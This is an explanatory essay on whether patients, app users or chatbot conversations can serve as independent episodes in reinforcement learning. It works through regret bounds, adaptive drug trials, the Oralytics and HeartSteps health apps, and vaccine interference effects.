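# Whether patients, users or conversations can serve as independent episodes for deployed learning systems

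## The episodic model and the claim that a patient is an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting, receiving a numerical score, and adjusting its behaviour to score higher later. Much of the theory assumes that this happens in separate rounds, called episodes. Games are the usual example. In chess, the pieces return to their starting positions before each game, so a blunder can lose only the current game, and a beginner can make many blunders without lasting harm.

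Papers in the field often treat a patient, an app user or a chatbot conversation as an episode. The theory's guarantees about learning from mistakes apply to episodes, so whether they hold in a hospital or on a video site depends on whether the treatment of one patient or user leaves the next one's situation unchanged.

### A clinic that treats patients in turn

A clinic that treats chest infections might let a learning program choose the drug. Each patient comes on five consecutive days. At every visit the program reads the patient's *state*, which is one of ten grades of illness, and picks an *action*, either one of two antibiotics or no drug. Each action brings a *reward*, a number between 0 (much worse) and 1 (well) based on the patient's condition the next day. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, and it may also depend on the day. Learning means replacing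 the current policy with a better one as the program treats more patients.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 16*, notes from a 2019 course on machine learning for healthcare, makes the same comparison to a game, with the patient's state as the board, the treatments as the moves and the outcomes as the rewards. Its example is sepsis, where a clinician may have to decide on a ventilator, then sedation, then drugs that raise blood pressure, each time considering the effect of the previous choice.

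*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A decision problem with that property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The clinic's ten grades of illness are not enough if, for example, a patient's allergic reaction on Monday changes how the drug affects her on Tuesday in a way that Tuesday's grade doesn't show.

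An *episode* is a sequence of at most H decisions that starts fresh and ends before the next episode begins. H is the *horizon*, which is five in the clinic. The *return* is the sum of the rewards within one episode, so a patient's return lies between 0 and 5. A *reset* between episodes puts the process back to a standard starting state or draws a new one from a fixed distribution. Because of the reset, according to the textbook chapter, "the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended".

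A few lines of code perform the reset in a simulator. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang distinguishes the decision task, which ends after finitely many steps, from the learning process, which is an infinite loop of such tasks with a "special resetting procedure" between them. A clinic has no such procedure. One patient leaves and another arrives, and calling a patient an episode means claiming that this change of patients serves as a reset.

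### Regret, and a bound on it

Theorists commonly judge a learner by its *regret*, the return it gave up by not knowing the best policy from the beginning. Write V*(s) for the expected return of the best policy when a patient starts in state s, and Vₖ(s) for the expected return of the policy that the program used on patient k. After K patients,

Regret(K) = Σ [V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K,

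where sₖ is the state in which patient k arrived. Recent theory papers such as *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) use the same sum, up to an expectation. If the best policy would earn a patient 4.2 on average and the policy in use earns 3.5, she adds 0.7 to the regret. Both terms start from the same sₖ. The formula takes the patient who came as given, and measures only how well the program treated her.

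Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and an episode has at most H rewards, so returns and expected returns all lie between 0 and H. No episode can therefore add more than H to the regret. In a five-day episode, a policy certain to kill the patient on the first day has a return of 0 and adds at most 5 to the regret. A policy that leaves her at the worst grade of illness for all five days also has a return of 0, so it adds the same amount. Because regret is based on expected returns, a policy that carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of a first-day death, but is otherwise as good as the best policy, adds about 0.05.

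Total regret is easiest to bound when there is no chance involved, so that each action in each state always has the same outcome. For that case, *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (Yang, Ni and Wang, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret never exceeds SAH, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Each combination of state and action can add to the regret only once, by at most H, because a single trial reveals its outcome. In the clinic, the bound is 10 × 3 × 5 = 150, however many patients it treats.

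Real patients vary, so one trial of a drug settles little. For finite MDPs with chance, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, prove that with high probability their algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most of order

√(SAH²K) + S²AH³,

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. (They write T for the number of episodes.) Before each patient the algorithm counts how often it has tried each treatment at each grade of illness, and averages what happened next. From those averages it computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the return, working backwards from the last day, and it picks the treatment with the highest optimistic estimate. A little-known drug has a wide range between the two estimates, so the program keeps trying it until the data rule it out.

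A rough calculation (not the paper's proof) explains the form of the first term. It treats each of the SA combinations of state and action as an unknown average on a scale of H. After k patients, each combination has had about k/(SA) trials. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the typical error is about H√(SA/k). Summing this over K patients gives roughly 2H√(SAK), which matches the first term, √(SAH²K), apart from the factor of two. No algorithm can improve on the order of that term in general, because a lower bound of the same order holds for every learner.

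Dividing the bound by K gives an upper limit on the average gap per patient, which falls towards zero as K grows. This is a strong result for a program that starts with no information about the drugs, but the fall can be slow. With the clinic's numbers, and the omitted factors set to one (in practice they raise the figures), the average gap is at most about 4.0 out of 5 after 10,000 patients, 0.46 after 100,000 and 0.065 after a million. Below about 8,000 patients the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 5, the most any patient can lose. The second term of the bound, which does not grow with K, is larger than the first until K passes S³AH⁴, here 1,875,000 patients, which is more than a town clinic will ever treat, although a popular app might have that many users in a week.

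The regret bound does not protect any particular patient. At a million patients it allows a total regret of roughly 65,000, which could be 13,000 people who each lose the full 5 while everyone else receives optimal care. Dann and colleagues note that a regret bound gives no nontrivial guarantee for an individual episode, because it does not reveal which gaps are small. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) calls regret an average-case metric and observes that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

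Dann and colleagues propose policy certificates as a remedy. Before each episode, the program also outputs an interval for the expected return of its current policy and an upper limit on the gap between that policy and the best one. If the limit is too high, a doctor can take over. This is a clear improvement on a regret bound alone, but the certificate covers only expected return, so a patient can still do badly by chance even when the certificate is excellent. The certificate also assumes the same episodic model as the regret bound.

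### Where theorists name patients and customers

Dann and colleagues also name real units. Their example is a drug treatment task "where each patient is one episode", and they add automated customer service, where a company might lower its price for a customer whose certificate is poor. Their basic setting assumes a fresh start, with every episode beginning in the same fixed state and every next state coming from the same unknown probabilities. They don't argue that patients or customers behave like this, and a theorem doesn't require such an argument.

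*Episodic Multi-armed Bandits* (Tekin and van der Schaar, 2018) describes two intended applications, medical screening and web-based education. In screening, the program chooses among a mammogram, an ultrasound and an MRI scan, reads a score after each test, and eventually takes a stop action that ends the episode and leads to a final assessment. The state can represent the likelihood of cancer. The terminal reward reflects a detection, a missed detection or a false alarm, and the costs can be the prices of the tests. In education, the program chooses a sequence of teaching materials, using quiz marks to select the next item, and the final exam measures success.

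Here too independence is an assumption. The model resets the state to 0 at the start of each episode, on the grounds that no feedback has come in yet. This means that the program has learned nothing about this patient so far, but what was done to earlier patients may still have affected her. In screening such effects may be small, since a scan changes little beyond the patient it examines, apart from occupying the scanner. They seem larger in education, where a student who has sat the exam can describe it to the next.

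The practice of treating each patient as an episode is older than these papers and has continued. Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu (2014), in *Online learning in MDPs with side information*, write that "every new patient corresponds to a new episode in the decision problem". *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) uses nearly the same words for diagnosis, where a program either chooses the next measurement or stops and names the disease. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), on training chatbots over several turns, treats a conversation as an episode. The state is the whole exchange so far, the starting state comes from a fixed distribution, and the episode can end when the customer has no further messages or the problem is solved.

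Research on privacy goes furthest in treating each person as one episode, because it builds that assumption into its definitions. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change an algorithm's output, so its definition must specify which data belong to which person, and treating each episode as a different user is a simple way to do that. *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this view "natural" in many applications. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) calls it "common" in personalised services and cites Google's keyboard app. Both papers are describing a convention. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020), whose main example is personalised medical treatment, raises the question of whether the algorithm would leak more about a user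 who returns. That user would account for two episodes, and any effects of the first on her would carry over into the second.

The proofs still hold for episodes, and an example in an introduction is only meant to motivate them. But a hospital that wants to rely on the bound has to supply the missing argument that a patient is an episode, so it needs to know what that argument must establish.

### Four conditions

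Calling a patient, a user or a conversation an episode, so that a mistake with one costs the next nothing, takes four conditions.

1. *Independent start*: who arrives next, and in what state, does not depend on earlier decisions. Yang and colleagues write this into their model, in which each episode starts from a state "that does not depend on the history". It fails if news of a bad reaction keeps people away from the clinic until they are gravely ill.

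2. *Stable response*: given its state and the action, a unit responds in a way that earlier decisions have not altered. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states it in a few words: "the model is fixed across episodes". It fails if heavy prescribing to earlier patients has bred resistant bacteria, so that the same antibiotic now does less for a patient at the same grade of illness.

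3. *Complete loss*: a unit's own reward counts all the harm that a decision causes, within fixed bounds. The formula for regret has no other place to enter harm, because the H rewards of the episode are the whole account. It fails if the program sends a man home while he is still infectious and his daughter, who never becomes a patient, falls ill.

4. *Continuation*: another episode follows whatever happened in the last one. Huang makes this part of the definition of an episodic learning process, in which every terminal state leads into the next episode in the same way, whatever action the program takes there. It fails if a death leads the health authority to close the clinic.

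Independent start, stable response and continuation together exclude *carry-over*, which is any effect of decisions made in one unit on the state, response or existence of later units. Complete loss is a separate condition because an episode's loss can omit harm even when no other patient is affected, as when a drug damages someone's kidneys a year after the fifth visit.

Which condition a case breaks can depend on what the clinic records. If the state is only a grade of illness, resistant bacteria alter the response. If the state also includes a laboratory test of each patient's strain, the effect remains, but it now appears in the starting states of later patients and so breaks the independent start condition.

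### What the model allows

The conditions allow earlier patients to influence how later ones are treated. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* defines an episodic learning algorithm as a set of maps, one per episode, each of which takes the record of all earlier episodes and returns the policy for the next. The twelfth patient's treatment therefore depends on how the first eleven fared, and this dependence is necessary for learning.

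Ganesaraman and Kosorok (2026), in *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data*, draw the line between memory and carry-over with unusual precision. They study health programs on phones and wearable devices that pool data from all patients, re-estimate the policy after each batch, and apply the new policy to the same cohort. The patients' histories therefore depend on one another, and the ordinary statistics for independent trajectories no longer apply. Yet the paper assumes that the initial states are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that, given everything recorded so far, a patient's next state depends only on her own present state and her own treatment, by a law that is the same for all patients at all times. Other people's data can reach her by one route, the choice of treatment. (Their patients stay in the program without a fixed end, and none drops out,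 so this is not an episodic model, but the distinction fits one equally well.)

That suggests a practical test. The first question is whether anything the program did to earlier patients could still change how a patient fares once her state and treatment are held fixed. The second is whether it could have changed her state on arrival, and the third is whether it could have changed whether she came at all. If any answer is yes, there is carry-over, however careful the algorithm; otherwise, the only link between patients is the program's memory of earlier ones.

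Patients may also differ from one another. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) let measurements taken at the start of treatment determine how each patient responds. Each episode then in effect has its own MDP, and the program learns how the MDPs vary with the measurements. The second algorithm of Dann and colleagues does something similar, and regret then compares the program with the best policy for each patient's measurements. Their framework also allows an adversary to choose the measurements. In a simulation of four million episodes, they changed the mix of cases halfway through, much as a regional outage would change the complaints reaching a call centre. The certificates and the true gaps rose together (correlation 0.94).

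An outage comes from outside the program, whereas a run of unusual patients can also result from the clinic's own earlier decisions, if those drove ordinary patients away. A theorem that allows patients to arrive in any order does not distinguish the two, because each patient enters the sum with whatever state she brought. What the sum then measures is a separate problem. The difference is decisive for the claim that a mistake with one patient does not harm the next, because patients can still start independently after an outage, but not when the clinic's decisions have driven patients away.

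## Patients in an adaptive drug trial and users of a health app

As results come in, some drug trials raise each new patient's chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far. Statisticians call this response-adaptive randomisation. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, class it as a mature use of reinforcement learning, in which each patient usually counts as an episode with one decision. When the disease isn't infectious, such a trial is probably the strongest example of a patient being an episode.

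### Thompson sampling with two drugs

Suppose that drug A helps 60% of patients and drug B helps 40%, and that nobody knows this when the trial begins. A common way to set the odds is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each drug, the program keeps a probability distribution over the possible response rates. Both distributions start flat, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. When a patient arrives, the program

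1. draws one response rate at random from each distribution,
2. gives the patient the drug with the higher draw,
3. records whether she responds, and
4. updates that drug's distribution, upwards after a response and downwards after a failure.

The first patient has an even chance of receiving either drug. If the first patient receives A and responds, the next patient's chance of A rises to two-thirds. If that patient receives B and doesn't respond, the third patient's chance of A is five-sixths. This is a large change based on only two patients, and with different luck it would have favoured B. The chances become more stable with more data. After five patients have taken each drug, with three responses to A and two to B, the chance of A is 72%. After 20 patients have taken each drug, with 12 responses to A and 8 to B, it is about 90%.

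A patient's return here is 1 if she responds and 0 if she doesn't. The best policy gives everyone A and has an expected return of 0.6 per patient, so each patient on B adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the regret. A conventional trial that splits 200 patients equally has 100 expected responses instead of 120, a regret of 20. Thompson sampling usually has less regret, because it assigns a smaller share of patients to B as the evidence against B grows. If the patients really are separate episodes, the loss falls entirely on those given B, and later patients arrive no sicker because of it.

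Francis Giles and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston reported an adaptive trial in 2003. They treated 34 people aged 50 or over who had acute myeloid leukaemia with unfavourable chromosome changes. One group received a standard pair of drugs, idarubicin and cytarabine. The other two groups received a newer drug, troxacitabine, one with idarubicin and the other with cytarabine. The odds of being assigned to each treatment began equal and shifted towards the treatments with more early remissions. The standard pair produced remissions in 10 of 18 patients, troxacitabine with cytarabine in 3 of 11, and troxacitabine with idarubicin in none of 5. The researchers dropped the two troxacitabine combinations one after the other.

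An equal split would have given 11 or 12 people the combination that produced no remissions, so the design probably spared several patients a poor treatment. But it also left little evidence about the combination, since a treatment that works for 40% of patients will fail in five patients in a row about 8% of the time.

### The four conditions in a drug trial

Leukaemia doesn't spread between patients, and a drug given to one patient doesn't affect another's bone marrow, so independent start and stable response are plausible. Continuation also holds, unless something in the trial causes it to close. The case for complete loss is weaker. The Houston trial used early remissions to adjust the odds of assigning each treatment, yet survival was about the same on all three. With 34 patients, that could mean remission was a poor guide to survival, or that the trial was too small to show a difference.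 Either way, the reward used to assign treatments left out most of what happened to patients afterwards.

A simulator can easily start each episode afresh. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built *EpiCare*, an artificial benchmark for long-term care in which every episode begins with a new patient in a random state of disease. They generated 131,072 episodes for each of eight invented diseases. With that much data, several learning methods beat a simulated clinician, but they lost that advantage with the small and moderate amounts of data typical of real healthcare. Patients in a drug trial may well be independent, but there are few of them.

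Results also come late. If a patient enrols every five days and a response takes 50 days to show, ten people start treatment before the program has learned anything. In the two-drug example, the expected number of responses among these ten is one lower than if they had all received the better drug, because each has an even chance of getting the worse one. Strictly speaking, these patients aren't separate episodes, since each begins before the last has ended. But no patient makes another's condition worse, and theorists can repair the proofs by allowing for the delay, although the resulting bound is larger.

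Drift over time is a bigger problem. Suppose the two drugs are equally good, but the hospital starts to diagnose the disease earlier, so the response rate rises from 40% in the first year to 60% in the second. The trial gives each drug to 50 people in the first year. In the second, after a lucky run for A, it gives A to 80 people and B to 20. At those response rates, A ends with 68 responses from 130 patients (52%) and B with 32 from 70 (46%). The whole gap arises because A went to more of the later, healthier patients, and it disappears when the drugs are compared within each year.

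In 2018, Sofía Villar, Jack Bowden and James Wason calculated how much time trends raise the rate of false positives in response-adaptive trials, and tested several corrections. They said the most common cause of these trends is a change in the patients recruited, and that trials for rare diseases are a particular worry because recruitment takes years.

As with the outage at the call centre, the episodic claim depends on whether the drift would have happened anyway. Drift caused by earlier diagnosis would have, so it can mislead the program but isn't carry-over. A trial can also cause drift. Once doctors hear that the new drug is ahead, they may refer different patients. A patient who understands the design has a reason to wait, since later patients have better odds of getting the better drug. Both kinds of drift are carry-over because they break independent start.

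Sharing a clinic is another way one patient's treatment can affect another's. If the program sends most patients to drug A, the nurses get more practice at handling A's side effects, and A's results improve. A chance early lead for A can therefore lead to a real improvement in its results. If A also takes six hours to infuse, each patient on it keeps someone else waiting for a chair. Comparing patients within the same month corrects the estimate for a general trend, but it can't show whether the trial caused that trend. Finding that out requires outside evidence, such as results from similar patients treated elsewhere, or a design that randomises whole clinics. These effects are probably small for a drug in tablet form with patients from many hospitals, but they need checking in a single specialist unit.

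### One patient, two treatments

In a crossover trial, each patient provides two units because she receives both drugs. Half the patients take A then B, and the other half take B then A. Comparing each patient with herself removes much of the variation between people, so the trial needs fewer patients. But any effects that remain from the first period carry over into the second.

The usual remedy is a *washout*, a stretch without treatment between the two periods. For many drugs, the amount in the body halves over a fixed time, called the half-life, so about 3% is left after five half-lives. A drug with a half-life of one day needs a washout of about five days, if its effects end when the drug is gone.

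Without a long enough washout, the comparison is biased. Suppose A lowers a pain score by 3 points and B lowers it by 1, and half of each effect persists into the next period. Patients who start with A improve by 3 points and then by 2.5, of which 1.5 is left over from A. Patients who start with B improve by 1 point and then by 3.5. A's estimated average advantage is therefore 1.5 points, although the true figure is 2.

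A washout can't reset a patient whom the first treatment has changed permanently. The treatment may have cured her, damaged her kidneys or caused a lasting allergy. Psychotherapy may have taught her something she can't unlearn. The disease may also progress during the washout, or be too dangerous to leave untreated. Crossover trials therefore suit stable, long-term conditions such as migraine or asthma. Even then, a washout is only an approximate reset, and it depends on knowing how long every relevant effect lasts.

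### Six volunteers in one morning

Independence between patients has little value if researchers don't wait to learn from one patient before dosing the next. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, researchers first gave humans TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. They dosed eight healthy men about ten minutes apart, six with the drug and two with a placebo. Within 90 minutes of his infusion, each of the six given the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction. Several of their organs failed and all six needed intensive care, but they survived.

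As far as anyone knows, none of these men harmed another. Each arrived healthy and reacted to his own dose, so independent start and stable response both held. But the other men had received the drug, or were about to, before the first man's reaction could serve as a warning. If the researchers had treated one man and waited a day, the other five would very probably have escaped harm. Afterward, a British government expert group recommended dosing volunteers in sequence, with time to observe each one. European guidance has since advised giving a new drug to one person before the rest of the group, a practice trialists call *sentinel dosing*.

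A regret bound assumes this order of events, in which the policy can change before each patient. If six patients are dosed at once, all six are treated under the same policy, and a bad policy causes six times the loss. The wait between doses must also be long enough for the harm to appear. A day is enough for a violent immune reaction, but not for liver damage that takes a month to appear.

### Messages that lose their effect

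Health apps make far more decisions about each person than drug trials do. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, a survey first released in 2022, compares the two. It gives two to four decisions as typical for trials of treatment sequences, spaced widely enough for delayed effects to show. An app may make hundreds or thousands, minutes or hours apart, which leaves little time for the effect of one message to fade before the program decides on the next.

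Oralytics is an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. It works with an electric toothbrush that records each session, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt before the user's usual brushing time. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's first deployment, from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 people through dental clinics in Los Angeles, at about five every two weeks. Each took part for 70 days, so the algorithm made 140 decisions per person.

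The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling. It predicts how much a prompt will help based on the time of day, the user's brushing over the past week, the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, and whether the user opened the app the day before. The quality score for a session is the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, capped at 180.

A prompt that helps today can make tomorrow's prompt less useful. Users may stop noticing a repeated message (*habituation*), or the messages may annoy them (*burden*) and lead them to delete the app. There is direct evidence from HeartSteps, an app that suggests going for a walk. In its first deployment, with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the app assigned suggestions at random, with odds of 60 to 40. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that the suggestions raised step counts at first, but the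 effect faded over the six weeks of the study.

Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores such later effects, because it treats each decision as complete in itself. A full model of how every message alters the user's future would capture them, but the Oralytics team expected too little data, and too much noise, to estimate one. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, chose to change the reward. After a prompt, the algorithm learns from the brushing score minus a cost,

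C = ξ₁ × [B > 111 and A > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [A > 0.8].

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. B is the user's average brushing score over the past week, and A is the share of the week's decisions that led to a prompt. Both averages give recent sessions more weight, about 11% for the latest and 4% for the one a week before. The team tuned the two penalties, ξ₁ and ξ₂, in simulations. If a user brushes well, with a score of 115, and has had prompts 60% of the time, prompting her again adds the penalty ξ₁. It adds nothing for a poor brusher who has had as many prompts, because the team believed that people who already brush well are more easily annoyed by prompts. The penalty ξ₂ applies to every user who has had prompts more than 80% of the time.

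In a full model, a message is worth sending only if its immediate benefit exceeds the future brushing it puts at risk. The cost term is a crude estimate of that future loss, as Trella and colleagues acknowledge. They could not measure the loss beforehand because their data came from two earlier studies, with 45 users between them, in which no messages were sent. The thresholds and penalties therefore rest on expert judgement and on simulations in which the team assumed how quickly users would tire.

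For the second and third deployments of HeartSteps, analysts instead used data from the first to build a full model of how suggestions affect later activity, then used the model to estimate the long-run value of each choice. The deployed algorithm learned from the sum of this estimate and the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. The estimate has a firmer basis in data than a hand-made penalty. Its weakness, according to Gazi and colleagues, is that the data came from other people. The first users were healthy but sedentary, while the later ones had high blood pressure.

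### The message, the day or the user

The Oralytics algorithm formally treats each message decision as a separate episode with a horizon of one. This doesn't describe users accurately, and the algorithm includes a cost term to compensate. A morning prompt raises the share of recent prompts, which is part of the state at the evening decision, so independent start fails. If the prompt also irritates the user in a way the recorded features don't capture, stable response fails. If the user deletes the app, there is no next message, so continuation fails.

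Treating each day as an episode groups the morning and evening decisions together, but habituation carries over from one day to the next, and the cost term itself covers the past week. The day may still be a sensible period for measuring results. An early plan for the fifth HeartSteps deployment groups several suggestions under one daily reward, the user's commitment to being active that day. Measuring by the day doesn't make the days independent, though, because a user annoyed by Monday's messages is still annoyed on Tuesday.

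The user is the best choice of episode, because all the habituation and burden from the messages then lower the return of the episode in which they occur. A new participant has never seen the messages, and another user's boredom doesn't make her ignore them. People from the same dental clinic might complain to each other, but this connects their episodes only weakly. Users' habits also change for unrelated reasons. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that people brush their teeth around a usual time of day, which shifts as their routines change. This makes prompts harder to time, but it happens within the episode and isn't caused by earlier users' messages.

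It remains doubtful that the loss is complete, even for the user. The score covers 70 days of brushing, but tooth decay develops over years. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, health apps usually optimise a short-term outcome and rely on outside knowledge to link it to long-term health. A person who learns to ignore Oralytics may also ignore the next health app she tries, and the trial's rewards don't measure that.

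Treating each user as one episode makes the mathematical guarantee much weaker. The bound from Dann and colleagues can be used to estimate how much weaker, assuming that brushing scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the omitted factors are set to one, and users' situations fall into 16 states (two levels for each of the algorithm's four features). The figures are for the 72 participants whose data the trial could use.

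| Unit | Decisions per episode | Episodes | Bound on total regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 10,080 | about 1,080 | 10,080 |
| User | 140 | 72 | about 1.4 billion | 10,080 |

For messages, the bound limits the average loss to about 0.11 per decision, which would be useful if messages met the conditions for episodes. For users, who roughly meet those conditions, the bound gives no information. Only part of the fault lies in this particular proof, because the first term of the bound, whose order no algorithm can improve on in general, is already 6,720 with the user as the unit, two-thirds of the largest possible loss. A real algorithm may still do well, because people's responses are simpler than the worst case, but any assurance would then depend on that simplicity and need a separate argument.

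Oralytics also changes its policy during a user's episode, whereas in the usual episodic design learning happens between episodes. Every Sunday it re-estimates one shared model from all participants' data, so each person encounters about ten versions of the policy. A bad update would reach everyone in the trial that week, much as the doses at Northwick Park reached six men in one morning, though the consequences would be far milder.

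### What the Oralytics deployment found

Trella and colleagues checked whether chance could explain what the algorithm appeared to have learned. For each of 16 situations, they built a simulation from the trial data, removed any benefit of prompting in that situation, and ran the algorithm 500 times. The results supported the finding that prompts helped in the evening when people had brushed poorly (about 28 seconds), had received few prompts, and had not opened the app the day before. They also supported the finding that prompts did not help in the morning when people already brushed for about 100 seconds, had opened the app, and had received prompts 45% of the time. Morning prompts also appeared to help people who had brushed poorly, had received prompts equally often, and had not opened the app, but this apparent benefit was consistent with chance.

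The same simulation compared the shared model with a separate model for each person. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with sharing and 69.4 without it, a statistically clear but small difference. At the 25th percentile of users, the two were practically equal. Sharing did no measurable harm on average, but the evidence that it helps is modest and comes from a simulated version of the trial.

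A later paper, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), reports that the Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and that the app then used schedules already stored on people's phones. In MiWaves, a similar app for people who use cannabis, a mix-up over who was still enrolled gave one participant the message choice meant for another. The software had connected two people who had no contact, but only through the choice of message, and the team fixed the fault within a day.

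It is still unknown whether Oralytics improves dental health. A larger randomised trial compares people who receive its coaching with people whose brushing is only recorded. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. Participants follow their instructions for 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. This is almost twice as long as in the first trial, so habituation has more time to appear.

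### Pooled data and dependent records

The shared model makes users' records statistically dependent, meaning that one user's result helps to predict another's. This is easy to confuse with carry-over. Suppose Ana and Ben both use Oralytics and never meet. If Ana responds well to prompts this week, Sunday's update raises Ben's chance of a prompt next week from 20% to 80%. Ben brushes for 100 seconds with a prompt and 80 without, so his expected brushing time is 96 seconds if Ana responded well and 84 if she didn't.

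But what happened to Ana doesn't change how Ben responds to a prompt. He brushes for 100 seconds either way, so by Ganesaraman and Kosorok's distinction this is memory and not carry-over. If the update was a mistake, the regret formula counts Ben's lost brushing time under Ben.

The dependence matters when analysing the trial afterwards. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average assumes that people's records are independent. With 72 users and a correlation of only 1/72 between every pair, the variance of the average nearly doubles, and a correct confidence interval is about 40% wider than the usual formula gives. Adding users does not necessarily fix the problem, because each person's influence on the shared model shrinks but affects more people.

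In 2020, Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy showed that a standard estimate of a treatment's effect can lose its usual bell-shaped distribution when a learning algorithm has chosen the treatments. This happens when two treatments are equally good, because the algorithm never settles on a stable split between them and its final allocation depends on chance results early on, even in a very large trial. Zhang and colleagues later extended the analysis to algorithms that pool data from many users over time. According to a summary by Gazi and colleagues, valid confidence intervals are possible if the treatment probabilities change smoothly with the data, but the intervals must be wider than for independent users. If the algorithm's rule jumps from one choice to another and its model describes users imperfectly, a person's treatment probabilities may never settle, however many people join.

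Oralytics follows this advice. Standard Thompson sampling gives the drug, or the prompt, whenever its random draw is higher, however small the margin. Oralytics replaces that sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, so a small change in the data only slightly changes anyone's chance of a prompt. This seems to reduce brushing little, if at all. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, simulated Oralytics with a smooth rule and with a common rule that lets the chance of a prompt jump, and the two earned comparable rewards.

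## Patients who share an infection

Leukaemia patients can plausibly serve as separate episodes because their disease doesn't spread. Infections do spread, so treating one person changes what other people catch. For example, a vaccinated woman is less likely to infect her neighbours. Antibiotics, however, can harm a patient's neighbours, because they kill the susceptible bacteria in her body and leave room for resistant ones, which the neighbours may then pick up.

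Statisticians call it *interference* when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. The ordinary analysis of a trial assumes there is none, so each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the treatment's effect on that patient is the difference between them. With interference, a patient's outcome can also depend on who else receives the treatment. There are 1,024 ways to distribute a vaccine among ten people, and each person could in principle have a different outcome under each. Defining the vaccine's effect on one person therefore requires specifying which of the other nine receive it.

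*Designs for Vaccine Studies* states that the assumption of no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, usually fails for infectious diseases. Researchers often make the assumption anyway, according to *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026).

### Direct and indirect effects of a vaccine

In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran precisely defined the effects that interference creates. Epidemiologists already had the concepts, but *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) credits the pair with extending them to whole groups and populations, using a two-stage randomised trial. Researchers first assign each group at random to a vaccination plan, then choose at random who within the group gets the vaccine.

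Suppose they do this with towns of 1,000 people. Some towns get no vaccine, and in the others half the people do. The average results after one season are:

| Plan | Unvaccinated people who fall ill | Vaccinated people who fall ill | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | none vaccinated | 20% |
| Half vaccinated | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 6% |

Write μ(a, α) for the risk of illness under plan α, where a is 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one. Let α₁ be the plan without vaccine and α₂ the plan that vaccinates half the town. In the notation of *Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators of Vaccine Effects Accommodating Partial Interference and Censoring* (2019), simplified a little, the effects are:

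- *Direct effect*: μ(0, α₂) − μ(1, α₂) = 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. It compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people under the same plan.
- *Indirect effect*: μ(0, α₁) − μ(0, α₂) = 20 − 10 = 10 points. It compares unvaccinated people under the two plans.
- *Total effect*: μ(0, α₁) − μ(1, α₂) = 20 − 2 = 18 points, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

A trial confined to half-vaccinated towns would measure only the direct effect. Its estimate would be 40 cases prevented per town (8% of 500), although the plan prevented 140. The definitions also rely on *partial interference*, meaning that people can affect others in their own town but not in other towns.

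Indirect effects can be large. *Randomization inference with general interference and censoring* (2018) reanalyses data on a cholera vaccine, and in one version assumes that people affect those living within 500 metres. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated delay in falling ill is 0.7 from a person's own vaccination and 4.0 from her neighbours'. Together, these imply that cholera would arrive about 110 times sooner if nobody had the vaccine than if everyone did. Both situations are hypothetical, so this figure depends heavily on the model. However, the evidence for some protective effect held under all three of the paper's assumptions about who affects whom.

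A program that treats each person as an episode counts only the vaccine's benefit to that person, which in the half-vaccinated town is an 8-point reduction in the risk of illness. If the side effects were as bad as a 9% risk of illness, the program would withhold the vaccine, even though each dose had prevented an average of 0.28 cases across the town. With antibiotics, the program makes the opposite error and prescribes too much.

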